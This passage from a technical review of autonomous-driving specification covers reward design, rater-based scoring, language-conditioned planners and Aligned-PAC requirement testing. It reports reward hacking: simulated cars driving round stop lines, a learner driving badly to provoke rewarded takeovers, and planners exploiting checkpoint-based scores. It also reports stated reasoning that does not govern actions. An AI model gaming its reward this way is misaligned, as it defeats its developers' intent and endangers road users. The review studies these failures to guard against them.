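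The obvious remedy is to add reward terms, such as a penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian, but these quickly become hard to define. Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a stop line. Two cars may be far enough apart that neither needs to yield, or one may slow for a bend and seem to give way. The researchers suggest learning such behaviour from human data, but the model can then also learn people's rolling stops.

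Mistakes in a reward can spread beyond the model trained on it. In *TerraTransfer*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a driving network by self-play on a similar weighted reward, then used it to teach a second network that drives from camera images. The second network learns to match the first one's choice of action in each scene. If the first has learned to drive round stop lines, the second will probably learn to do the same, and its developers will find no bad example in any human recording to explain the behaviour.

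### Treating the reward as evidence

The designers in these examples all had particular roads in mind when they wrote their rewards. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, reliable only for the situations the designer considered.

Their main assumption is that a designer tends to write a reward that produces good behaviour in those situations. Let *w* be a candidate for the true reward, w̃ the written reward and M̃ the set of situations considered. The probability that *w* is what the designer really wants is then

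P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ lists the features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in M̃, such as arrivals and red lights run, so w·φ̃ is how well that behaviour scores under *w*. P(w) is the probability of *w* before anyone sees the written reward, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

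The Tartu loophole makes a small example. Suppose an engineer considers only roads where a kerb separates the two directions, so a car can enter a junction only across the stop line. Arriving earns 1 point, waiting at the light costs 0.1 and crossing the red line costs 1. There are three candidates for what the engineer wants:

- A: cars must not cross the line on red.
- B: cars must not enter the junction on red by any route.
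- C: red lights do not matter.

On the roads with kerbs, waiting scores 0.9 under all three candidates. Running the light scores 0 under A and B, and 1 under C. For simplicity, suppose that the engineer could have written only two rewards, one that makes cars wait and one that makes them run the light, and that β is 5. An engineer who wants A or B would write the first reward with a probability of e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + e^0), or 99%. An engineer who wants C would write it with a probability of e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + e^5), or 38%. If the three candidates were equally likely at first, A and B now have a probability of 42% each and C has 16%.

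The written reward penalises crossing the line, exactly as in A, but B is just as probable because the two never differ on a road with a kerb. Now the car reaches a junction without one:

| Action | A | B | C | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Drive round the line | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |

A car that takes the written reward literally drives round the line, because that scores 1 and waiting scores 0.9. If it plans with all three candidate rewards instead, it waits. When the queue is so long that waiting scores only 0.5, driving round the line has the higher average (0.58 against 0.50), but waiting still has the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case because planning with the average discards the information about uncertainty.

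"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world where a robot has to reach a target. The reward's designer had considered grass and dirt but not lava, which appeared only in the test. A robot that optimised the reward as written often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The method also worked when the robot had no lava sensor and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. It worked less well when a classifier had first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because lava could then be classified as target.

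That last result suggests a similar risk in driving, because a detector with ten classes assigns everything it reports to one of those predefined classes. The method has other limits, most of which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. The candidates must include the true reward or something close to it, so someone or something has to supply candidate B. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the candidates may include rewards the designer could not have written, which helps, but the car still needs a feature that registers entry into a junction. The calculation also requires solving a planning problem many times, which is much harder in traffic than on a grid.

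Worst-case planning is also overly cautious, because it avoids unfamiliar things whether they are good or bad. A car might refuse a diversion over temporary metal plates because no designer had considered them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the method to be most useful for identifying when to ask the designer a question.

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer provides more evidence in advance by writing a separate reward for each of several environments. The method combines these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward. In the example, the engineer would write a second reward for a junction without a kerb, see the car drive round the line and add a penalty for doing so. Candidate A would then lose most of its probability. The engineer still has to think of a junction without a kerb, but doesn't have to write one reward that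 works everywhere.

### Comparing and rating trajectories

People who can't write down a rule for yielding may still recognise good yielding when they see it. A common way to use this ability is to show someone two trajectories for the same scene and ask which is better. A model then gives each trajectory a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores to fit the answers according to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

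If nine out of ten people prefer A, the fitted difference in *r* is ln 9, or about 2.2. A planner can then train on *r* as its reward, including in scenes that nobody compared.

A safety driver who takes the wheel also expresses a preference. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo et al., 2025), a person watches a model drive in a simulator and can take over at any time. At each takeover, training pushes the estimated value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the model's action towards −1, then passes these values back to the moments that led to the takeover. The method treats the absence of a takeover as approval.

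Peng and colleagues decided against giving the model a reward of +1 whenever the person was in control. In a preliminary experiment with that reward, the model kept driving badly because it had learned that this made the person take over, which earned the reward.

For its dataset of rare situations, Waymo asked raters to score trajectories instead of comparing them. According to Xu and colleagues, a prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories, software narrows them to about a dozen varied ones, and the rater picks three, at least one of which must be appropriate. Each of the three starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They may deduct more if a trajectory has several faults.

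These instructions are themselves a debatable specification. Under the basic deductions, a trajectory with a near miss scores 8, the same as one that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. A trajectory with two major faults scores 6, the minimum to count as safe and feasible. Raters can deduct more in such cases, but the score then depends on their judgement. Guan and colleagues point out more generally that preference labels depend on what raters are told and how the scene is presented.

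How a trajectory is presented can affect its rating, because raters can see what the other road users did next. Suppose a car passes a parked van at 50 km/h and nobody steps out. A rater who knows that nobody did may find nothing wrong with the trajectory, but a careful driver would have slowed down in case someone did.

### From three ratings to a score

A planner seldom produces exactly one of the three rated trajectories, so Xu and colleagues need a rule for everything in between. They draw a box around each rated trajectory at three and five seconds. For a car travelling at 11 m/s or more, the box extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres forwards and backwards at three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. A prediction inside the box gets the rater's full score. Outside it, the score is

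s × 0.1^(d − 1),

where *s* is the rater's score and *d* is the distance from the rated position divided by the size of the box in that direction, taking the larger of the two results. The best score among the three trajectories counts. The scores at three and five seconds are then averaged, and the result can't fall below 4.

For example, a prediction 1.5 metres to the side of a perfect trajectory at three seconds scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. If it is back inside the box at five seconds, it scores 10 there and 6.6 overall.

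The boxes allow for harmless variation, but their size doesn't depend on what is beside the car. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a trajectory that passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare at five seconds. A prediction 1.6 metres closer would hit the cyclist but still be inside the box, so it would also get 10 for that moment. Because of the lower limit, a planner that turns right when all three rated trajectories turn left gets the same score, 4, as one that finds a sensible fourth option no rater considered.

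Even so, the rater score measures something that distance from the log does not. Among 19 systems submitted to Waymo, the two measures were only weakly related, and one system with an excellent distance score had a much lower rater score than most. AutoVLA and Poutine are similar systems that used reinforcement learning with different rewards. AutoVLA was rewarded for staying close to the log and reached a rater score of 7.56, while Poutine was rewarded on the rater score itself and reached 7.99. They also differed in their training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

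### A planner trained on the ratings

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a planner trained to imitate one logged path per scene produces near copies of that path, which gives raters nothing to choose between. The human driver's logged paths score 8.13 on average. The researchers generated 128 trajectories per scene with each of four existing planners and kept the highest-rated one, but the average score was still below 8.13.

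Their planner, DIAL, therefore also takes one of eight intentions as input: cruise, accelerate, slow down, turn left, turn right, change lane left, change lane right, or make a U-turn. For each training scene, it produces two trajectories per intention, sixteen in all. Each trajectory receives a reward based on the ratings, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. If the sixteen trajectories were nearly identical, their rewards would be almost equal and the planner would learn very little.

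Lu, Huang and colleagues trained on 338 of their 438 rated sequences and held back the other 100. On those 100, the score rose from about 7.7 to 8.21, slightly above the human average, though that average does not come from the same 100 sequences alone. The share of trajectories that landed inside a rater's box rose from 54.7% to 68.0%.

The gain was much larger on the training sequences than on the held-out ones. Over all 438 sequences, the score rose from 7.37 to 8.63. If every sequence counts equally, the score on the 338 training sequences must have risen from about 7.27 to 8.76, a gain of 1.5 points, compared with 0.5 on the held-out sequences. The researchers also chose the version of the planner that did best on the held-out sequences, so even the 0.5-point gain is a little larger than it would be on new scenes.

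Lu, Huang and colleagues noticed two ways a planner could exploit the rater score, and changed their training reward to prevent them. The score uses only the positions at three and five seconds, so a car could swerve into the next lane at four seconds and be back by five. They added checks at one, two and four seconds. The score also takes the best match among the three rated trajectories, so a planner could learn to aim for whichever highly rated one is easiest to match. They replaced the best match with a weighted average whose weights depend only on the raters' scores, but neither change deals with the cyclist inside the box.

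### Disagreement between raters, and scenes nobody rated

Average ratings can hide disagreement between raters. Suppose half the raters want the car to slow to walking pace for a child beside a pedestrian crossing, and the other half only want it to ease off the accelerator. If each half rates its preferred response 10 and the other 6, both responses average 8, just as they would if every rater had given both an 8. Pairwise comparisons would split 50 to 50, so the fitted difference between the responses would be zero, the same result as if the raters had no preference.

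Developers might want to know why raters disagree. If some raters are thinking of the child and others of the traffic behind, the people responsible for the car have to decide how it should weigh the two. If the instructions were vague, the developers can rewrite them. Xu and colleagues publish the spread of scores across trajectories but no figures on how far raters agreed about the same trajectory, so users of the dataset can't tell these causes of disagreement apart.

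Averaging the trajectories themselves would be worse, because if some raters want the car to pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the average path hits it. Waymo's score avoids this by keeping the three trajectories separate. In one published example, the rated options were to stay in the lane or change lanes, and a planner that drove fast between the two got the minimum score.

A scene that nobody rated has no boxes and no score, so DIAL can only rely on what it learned from other scenes. Developers can instead train a network to predict the ratings and use its predictions as a reward in any scene, but this predictor is also a learned function with limited labels. Suppose raters always marked down trajectories that crossed a solid line, and the lane ahead was free in every scene they saw. The predictor may then rate waiting forever behind a broken-down van above crossing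 the line to pass it. Reinforcement learning makes such errors worse because it searches for trajectories with high predicted ratings, including some that the predictor overrates.

### Instructions in words

A sentence such as "give way to people directing traffic" applies to many scenes, whereas a rating applies to one moment. A vision-language-action model can take such a sentence as input. *From Human Intention to Action Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which presents the *Intention-Drive* benchmark, describes one such model. An image encoder turns the camera picture into tokens, the units of data that a language model processes, and the software joins these to the tokens of the passenger's request. The language model then writes out the planned trajectory as a list of coordinates, just as it would write a sentence.

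The words can come from several places. The model has learned from large amounts of text and pictures before it sees any driving data, so it may connect a sofa on the motorway with something heavy to avoid. A developer could also put a page of the local traffic handbook into the input. One sentence about driving on the right would give the planner that kept left in Boston the information missing from its Singapore recordings. In the study on fine-tuning a model with Highway Code rules, each rule first had to be turned into a reward, whereas a handbook page needs no programming. But then nobody has defined "seriously reduced" visibility, and the model will interpret it in a way that the developers can't look up.

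General knowledge does seem to help in rare scenes, but less clearly than one might expect. These are rater scores on Waymo's dataset, including those of *DriveMA* (2026), a model whose developers trained its stated actions and its driving to agree:

| System | Language model | Rater score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
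| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| DriveMA, larger version | Yes | 8.08 |

The two best systems, Poutine and AutoVLA, use language models, but AutoVLA is barely ahead of Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight network that predicts positions directly from three cameras. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, also finds that results on this benchmark vary more among models with language than among those without. Poutine was trained with the rater score as its reward, so its lead can't be attributed to language alone. Xu and colleagues found that language-based systems gained more from extra driving datasets than the others did. They hypothesise that written reasoning helps a model transfer knowledge between datasets.

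The smaller version of *DriveMA* scores 8.06 overall but 7.25 on scenes that Waymo selected as especially challenging, where general knowledge should matter most.

### Requests from passengers

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model does what a passenger asks. They used 1,359 recorded driving scenes for training and 600 for testing. For each scene, a vision-language model wrote a request that fitted what the car had done. One request was to park next to the building on the right side of the road. A trajectory counts as a success if it is collision-free and physically possible, and if another vision-language model judges that it fulfils the request.

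The baseline, a model with about two billion parameters, collided in 2.1% of the tests, and its trajectories were on average 1.35 metres from the recorded ones. But it succeeded in only 35.6% of the tests, so in at least 62% it did not collide but failed to do what the passenger wanted.

Part of the reason may be that, according to Zheng and colleagues, language models lose some of their ability to interpret requests when developers fine-tune them for driving on a few fixed phrases. The small average distance is also less impressive than it looks, because the request describes a path the car really took. A model can get close to that path by driving normally and ignoring the request. A test without the request would show how much the words contributed, but the published results include only the run with the request.

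The 35.6% figure comes from one small model from 2025, and larger models may do much better. It also depends on an automatic judge, which can misread a scene in the same way as the model it is judging. The test does not check whether the car obeyed traffic law, so a car that stops beside the right building but on a pedestrian crossing could pass.

That omission matters because a passenger's request is a poor specification by itself. Someone who says "I'm late" probably wants the car to hurry, but not to run red lights. A human driver knows these limits without being told. The developers of an automated car need to rank requests below traffic rules, much as a rulebook ranks comfort below safety, and decide what the car does when it can't fulfil a request.

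### Whether the stated reasoning governs the action

Many of these models, including AutoVLA, HMVLM and Poutine, write a few sentences of reasoning before they produce a trajectory. If the sentences controlled the driving, engineers could read them to find out why a car stopped, and correct the reasoning when it was wrong. The sentences can influence the driving because they become part of the input for the trajectory, but the model also has the images and may rely on those alone.

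There are signs that what a model says is often only loosely connected to what it does. SimLingo drove into groups of pedestrians in the *Fail2Drive* tests, and it often described a car or cyclist that was not there. Guan and colleagues warn that training a model on verbal explanations can teach it to produce noisy ones. *DriveMA* makes agreement between words and actions an explicit training goal and credits its good scores partly to this.

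Agreement between what a model writes and how the car drives is weaker evidence than control, though. Suppose a model writes "slowing for the pedestrian" and the car slows down. The car may be slowing for the pedestrian, or it may be reacting to the brake lights ahead while the sentence describes the most noticeable thing in the picture. The text and trajectory would be the same in both cases, so a high rate of agreement can't show which explanation is correct.

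Engineers can test whether a model's text affects its driving by changing the text and leaving the images alone. Sisask and colleagues did something equivalent when they hid the stop lines and saw almost no change in who gave way. For a language-based model, engineers would replace "a pedestrian is about to cross" with "the crossing is empty" and let the model produce the trajectory again. If the car still stops, the sentence did not cause the stop. That may be the safer result, since the pedestrian is still in the images, but it means that engineers could not fix the driving by correcting the sentence.

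## Testing against requirements withheld from training

A model that has learned what its developers intended should also meet requirements they left out of its training. In the Tartu study, CARLA's own check for running red lights, which was not part of the training reward, detected the cars that drove round the end of the stop line.

In October 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two of the three researchers who proposed RSS, built a statistical theory on this idea and called it Aligned-PAC learning. Ordinary PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory concerns how well a model that fits a sample of examples will do on new examples from the same source. Aligned-PAC also covers how well the model will meet new requirements.

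### A population of requirements

The theory replaces the single training objective with a population of requirements, T. Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ). The loss function ℓ scores the model's behaviour, the distribution D sets the situations in which the requirement applies, and the threshold τ is the highest acceptable average loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call each triple a proxy because it stands in for one part of the real aim.

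Here are three such requirements, with invented figures for two planners:

| Requirement | Loss ℓ | Situations D | Threshold τ | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive much as people do | Distance from the human path, scaled from 0 to 1 | Ordinary roads | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Avoid hazards | 1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | People or obstacles in the car's path | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
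| Stop at stop signs | 1 if the car keeps rolling, otherwise 0 | Junctions with stop signs | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The aim is to find a model *h* that minimises

P_{(ℓ, D, τ) ~ T} ( E_{x ~ D} ℓ(h, x) > τ ),

which is the probability that *h* violates a requirement drawn at random from T. If the three requirements are equally likely, planner A scores 1/3 and planner B scores 0.

Planner A imitates people better, so an average over everyday driving could favour it, as in the earlier comparison of average losses. Here that lead doesn't raise its score, because both planners' imitation losses are already below 0.10. Even if A's imitation loss fell to zero, its score would still be 1/3. The rarity of hazards on the road doesn't affect the score either, because the hazard requirement has its own distribution, which contains only hazards.

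Easy requirements can still outweigh hazards if there are enough of them. Suppose the population contains 950 requirements about comfort and lane keeping and 50 about hazards. A car that violates every hazard requirement and no others then scores only 0.05. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that the probability of each requirement determines its relative importance. Developers who want assurance about hazards would have to treat the hazard requirements as a separate population.

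### Measuring the misalignment gap

Developers can train on only some of the requirements, so they need to know how far success on those overstates success on the rest. If a model's true average loss on a requirement is *r*, its violation is r − τ, or zero if r is below τ. Let R(h; T) be the average squared violation over the whole population and R(h; T_tr) the same average over the training requirements. The misalignment gap is

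G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_tr).

Suppose a planner meets all its training requirements but exceeds the threshold by 0.5 on a fifth of the population. The gap is then 0.2 × 0.5² − 0 = 0.05. A small gap is not enough by itself, because a planner that fails every requirement equally badly has a gap of zero.

The simple way to estimate the gap is to draw N fresh requirements from the population, test the model on *k* new examples of each, and average the squared violations. The developers then do the same for N random draws from the list of training requirements and subtract the result. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the estimate is within ε of the true gap, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

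N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε,

both rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln 80 is 4.382, so N is 3,506 and k is 10. The total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. The guarantee holds for any model, however large, provided that the developers fix it before the test.

An accuracy of 0.1 is also rather coarse, because the planner with a gap of 0.05 could receive an estimate of zero. For an accuracy of ε = 0.01, the developers would need 350,563 fresh requirements and about 70 million examples.

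Testing requires more examples partly because the simple estimator is biased upward. Suppose each example has a loss of 0 or 1, and the planner's true average loss is exactly at the threshold of 0.5, so the true violation is zero. In samples of ten random examples, the measured average will sometimes exceed 0.5. Averages below 0.5 count as zero violation, so they don't offset the ones above it, and the squared violation averages 0.0125. Testing each requirement on more examples reduces this bias, but testing more requirements doesn't.

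The multilevel estimator reduces the bias while testing most requirements on very few examples. It first scores many requirements on one example each. It then tests smaller and smaller groups of requirements on 2, 4, 8 and more examples per requirement, and compares the score from each full set of examples with the average score from its two halves. These differences measure how much the score changes each time the number of examples doubles, and adding them to the first score corrects it.

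With this method, the number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, so halving ε requires about four times as many examples instead of eight. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The constant matters a great deal in practice, though. With the values in the proof, the multilevel estimator needs about 4 million examples for ε = 0.1, far more than the simple estimator. It needs fewer examples only when ε is below about 0.0015, the point at which both need around 20 billion. It also uses about 300 times as many fresh requirements, a serious drawback if people have to write them. A tighter proof might lower these figures.

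### A pass-or-fail test

Developers may only want to know whether a model meets nearly all the requirements. For this purpose there is a cheaper procedure, in which they draw *n* requirements, test the model on *k* examples of each, and accept it only if it passes every one. Suppose the model really violates more than a fraction ε of the population by more than a margin γ. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that it then passes with a probability of at most δ if

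n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε and k = ln 2 / (2γ²),

again rounded up. With ε and γ at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, this takes 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples in total.

The margin γ is too large for hazards. If the collision threshold is 0.01, a planner that hits 10% of hazards exceeds it by only 0.09, so the certificate does not cover that violation. Reducing γ to 0.01 raises the number of examples to 3,466 per requirement, or 207,960 in total. The test can also reject an acceptable planner, since one whose true loss equals the threshold may fail by chance.

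### What combining learned models assumes

The theory also includes a training method called proxy-boosting. It starts with equal weights on all the training requirements and trains a model to minimise the weighted average loss. It then tests that model on fresh examples and shifts weight towards the requirements with the highest losses relative to their thresholds. After many rounds, all the models form an ensemble, and the car picks one at random for each drive.

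Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the ensemble will, with high probability, meet every training requirement under two assumptions. The first is that a single model can meet every requirement by a margin of at least γ. The second is that, for any weighting, training finds a model whose weighted loss is within ξ of the best possible, where ξ is smaller than γ. They don't claim that ordinary training always satisfies the second assumption.

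Both assumptions are demanding for a car. A loss can't be negative, so a collision threshold of 0.01 leaves a margin of at most 0.01. For *n* training requirements, the theorem guarantees success after

32 ln((n + 1)/δ) / (γ − ξ)²

rounds. With 100 requirements, δ = 0.05 and the full margin of 0.01, that is about 2.4 million trained models. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but then the developers no longer have this guarantee. Requirements can also conflict. If one calls for walking pace past the child beside the crossing and another treats the same slowing as needless, no model meets both.

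The guarantee also applies to the average collision rate over the random choice of model. If one model in an ensemble of 200 hits every hazard and the others hit none, the average is 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold even though passengers who get that one model are not safe.

### Scoring abilities separately

Some driving benchmarks already score driving abilities separately. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes Bench2Drive as the default benchmark for end-to-end models that drive in a simulator. The benchmark has 220 routes, each built around one difficult scenario and one ability. *MomADv2* (2026) lists the abilities as merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and responding to traffic signs. The score for an ability is the success rate on its routes, and the overall ability score is the average of the five, according to *BLUE* (2026).

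That average lets good results on four abilities hide a poor one on emergency braking, whereas Aligned-PAC would set a threshold for each ability.

The thresholds also need justification. Bench2Drive took its comfort limits from earlier work, which had fitted them to expert driving sampled ten times per second. *Comfortably Stuck* points out that earlier research had not examined whether such a check still measures what it was calibrated for when it is used in a simulator.

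A newer benchmark, NavSafe-∞, groups its scenarios into traffic crashes, crashes with vulnerable road users, traffic violations and traffic incidents. According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), a scenario counts as a success only if the car completes its task without a disallowed infraction, so comfort and partial progress can't raise the score. The planner DiffusionDrive stayed within the comfort limits in 97.7% of the measured segments but succeeded in only 21.0% of the scenarios, and in 11.7% of those with vulnerable road users.

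Distelzweig and colleagues apply the same principle within each scenario. The planner scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal, no matter how smoothly it drove.

### Withholding scenario types

Separate scores don't show whether a model can meet a requirement it has never trained on. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that CARLA benchmarks typically test models on the same scenarios they trained on, so a model may succeed by memorising them. Their benchmark, *Fail2Drive*, forbids developers to train on any of its 17 new scenario types or the objects in them. It allows pretraining on real-world recordings or material from the internet, because it would be impractical to trace everything in a large model's training data.

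The four strongest models lost only about 7% of their combined score in scenarios where slowing down was enough, but 33.6% where the car had to steer round unfamiliar objects and 53.6% where it needed a behaviour that was rare in training. Training had therefore prepared the models for some of the withheld requirements but not others, which a single overall score would have hidden.

Training can improve a model's performance on a type of scenario that was withheld from it. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a model that learned from situations just before it would have needed a takeover. The model then stopped at fully blocked roads in *Fail2Drive*, although its training scenarios did not include any. *RoG-DAgger* suggests that the model had learned to slow down or stop for anything blocking its path. The model's success rate on the altered routes was about 8 percentage points higher than SimLingo's.

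*Fail2Drive* is a good practical example of a withheld test, but it is some way from meeting the conditions of the theory. The table compares it with the pass-or-fail test for ε and γ of 0.1:

| The theory requires | *Fail2Drive* has |
|---|---|
| A threshold for each requirement | Success rates without a pass mark |
| Independent draws from a population | 17 types that the researchers chose |
| 60 requirements | 17 |
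| 35 examples of each | About six altered routes of each |
| A model that nobody changes in response to the test | A ban on training, but public routes that developers can study |

If a model passed all 17 types with 35 examples of each, and the types really were random draws, the developers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it violates no more than about 35% of the population by more than the margin. With six examples of each type, the formula gives no useful bound for this margin.

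### When a withheld test becomes a training set

The last condition in the table is easy to break. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that developers who use test results to change or select a model need a further independent test, or an analysis that accounts for the selection. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from before and after such a change. Its system adds separately programmed skills, such as merging, to an existing driving model. AI coding agents analyse records of test drives and then revise the skills.

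| Success on all 200 *Fail2Drive* routes | AutoMoT | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 64.0% | 67.2% |
| With skills developed on other routes | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| After revising the skills on *Fail2Drive* | 89.0% | 92.0% |

The middle row, which is the evidence about withheld requirements, shows a substantial improvement. The bottom row is partly a training result because the developers had used 68 of the 200 routes to revise and check the system.

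With AutoMoT, the final system succeeded on 94.7% of the other 132 routes. However, a split by route can leave the same scenario type on both sides of the split, so these new examples may not represent new requirements. To test generalisation across requirements, the developers would have to withhold whole scenario types.

Huang and colleagues kept another benchmark, the 36 long routes of Longest6, out of all their revisions. AutoMoT by itself had a driving score of 25 out of 100 on these routes, which rose to 36, 44 and 52 as they improved the skills elsewhere. This is better evidence that the improvements generalise, although a score of 52 still allows for many failures.

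### Who writes the population

The theorems take the population of requirements, T, as given, but no such list exists for driving, so someone has to write it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen population, and that choosing requirements that faithfully capture the intention remains an open problem. Having a large number of requirements doesn't solve this problem, because many could be near-duplicates. For example, 3,506 requirements might include 2,000 versions of a pedestrian stepping off a kerb and none about a passer-by directing traffic round a burst water main.

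Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate the requirements from a description of the intended behaviour. If the developers fix the generator in advance and use independent randomness for each draw, the draws are independent, which *Fail2Drive* can't offer. But the resulting certificate covers only the kinds of requirements this generator produces, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua recognise that the generator and the driving model may share blind spots. A generator that adapts to the model's failures could find more informative requirements, but the theorems don't cover it because they assume a fixed population.

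A situation that nobody imagined has zero probability in T, so sampling from T will never produce it. Lists of data conditions have the same limit. If the engineers of the Tempe car had written a population of requirements, they might well have left out people crossing the road away from a junction, as they did in their design. The car could then have passed every test and still failed to predict the woman's path.

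A partial remedy is to have people other than the developers, such as crash investigators, cyclists or wheelchair users, write some of the withheld requirements. If a car passes the developers' requirements but fails these, the original population was missing something that further draws from it would never have exposed. The theorems don't apply to this comparison, since the two lists come from different sources.

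Even with a good population of requirements, developers would not know how to train the car. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many training requirements a model needs before its success extends to unseen ones, and which properties of the requirements or the learning method determine that number. Their tests can show that a trained model does worse on unseen requirements, but developers still have to find out by experiment how to improve it.

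## What the vehicle should do when its specification does not cover the situation

A car will eventually encounter a situation that no rule, rating or test covers. Developers can't specify the right behaviour for it in advance, but they can specify a procedure in which the software flags the situation as unfamiliar, chooses a cautious action and, if necessary, requests help from a person. Afterwards, the developers study the recording and revise the specification.

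### Comparing a scene with the training data

The software can recognise an unfamiliar scene by comparing it with a description of the training data. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) tried this in *What Did I Learn?*, using nuPlan recordings from Boston and Singapore. They turned each moment into a knowledge graph, a network of labelled items and the relations between them. For example, a link between the car and a lane can show that the car is on that lane. A program then searched each graph for nine patterns, such as driving on a straight road, approaching a pedestrian crossing or having a vehicle ahead. The combination of patterns it found defined the type of scene.

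The planner's estimated competence in a scene *s* is

competence(s) = coverage(s) × (1 − complexity(s)),

where coverage(s) = min(n, c(s)) / n.

Here c(s) is how often the same combination occurs in the training data, and *n* is the number of occurrences that counts as enough. Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of three scores, for the variety of things in the scene, the number of obstacles such as cones and barriers, and the attention that nearby traffic requires. If *n* is 2,000 and a combination with a complexity of 0.3 occurs 500 times, coverage is 0.25 and competence is 0.175. With 2,000 or more occurrences, competence would be 0.7.

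Braat and colleagues trained a planner on the Singapore data and tested it on the Boston data. Its errors fell as competence rose, but the correlations were only between −0.087 and −0.103, so competence accounted for about 1% of the variation in the errors. In one scene with low competence, the planner correctly predicted that the car would stay behind a stationary vehicle.

High competence can be just as misleading. None of the nine patterns records which side of the road traffic uses, so a straight road in Boston counts as familiar to a planner trained only in Singapore. This difference in driving side caused the head-on collision in the study by Wang and colleagues. The patterns also don't distinguish a school bus from any other vehicle ahead. The counts can overstate experience too. The graphs are snapshots taken half a second apart, so the 508 roundabout scenes from Singapore amount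 to about four minutes of driving.

Braat and colleagues plan to add more patterns and to describe how scenes develop over time. This should improve the measure, but someone still has to think of a pattern before the program can search for it.

### Disagreement between copies of a model

Developers can also detect unfamiliar scenes without a list of patterns by using a deep ensemble. They train several copies of a network from different random starts and run them on the same scene. The copies should agree when the training data determine the answer and are more likely to differ when it depends on the random start, so the software can use the spread of their answers as a measure of uncertainty.

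Suppose five copies of a planner predict how far the car should move sideways over the next three seconds. On an ordinary road, they predict 0, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 metres, which has a standard deviation of 0.09 metres. At an unfamiliar obstacle, three copies predict no sideways movement and two predict 3 metres. The standard deviation is now 1.47 metres, so an alarm set at half a metre would go off.

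Results from the copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained give an idea of how well disagreement might work as an alarm. Two copies disagreed on only half of the unusual ObjectNet images, and on a quarter of the ordinary photos. Some of the alarms on ordinary photos would have been useful, since at least one copy is wrong whenever two disagree. More copies and newer models could do better.

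All five copies in an ensemble can also give the same wrong answer, because they may learn the same shortcut, such as changing lanes only when there are cones. Braat and colleagues add that methods like this require changes to the model and much more computing time, which is scarce in a moving car.

### Missed and false alarms

Most scenes are familiar, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 scenes, and 100 of them are unfamiliar in a way that matters. The developers can choose among three settings for the alarm:

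| Setting | Unfamiliar scenes flagged | Familiar scenes flagged | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95% | 5% | 5 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 20 | 999 | 7% |
| Strict | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The best alarm threshold depends on how the car responds to an alarm. If it only slows down a little, the developers may accept 4,995 false alarms to miss just five unfamiliar scenes. If it stops in its lane, those false alarms would cause thousands of needless obstructions and some rear-end collisions. The developers therefore have to specify the threshold and the response together. They could use two thresholds, so that a weak alarm slows the car and a strong one stops it.

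### Safety envelopes and backup components

A safety envelope is a set of limits, such as the minimum following distance in RSS, within which the car can still avoid a collision. The envelope lets developers use a learned planner that they can't fully verify, provided a simpler component checks each trajectory before the car follows it. If a trajectory would take the car outside the envelope, a conservative backup takes over, usually by braking along the current path.

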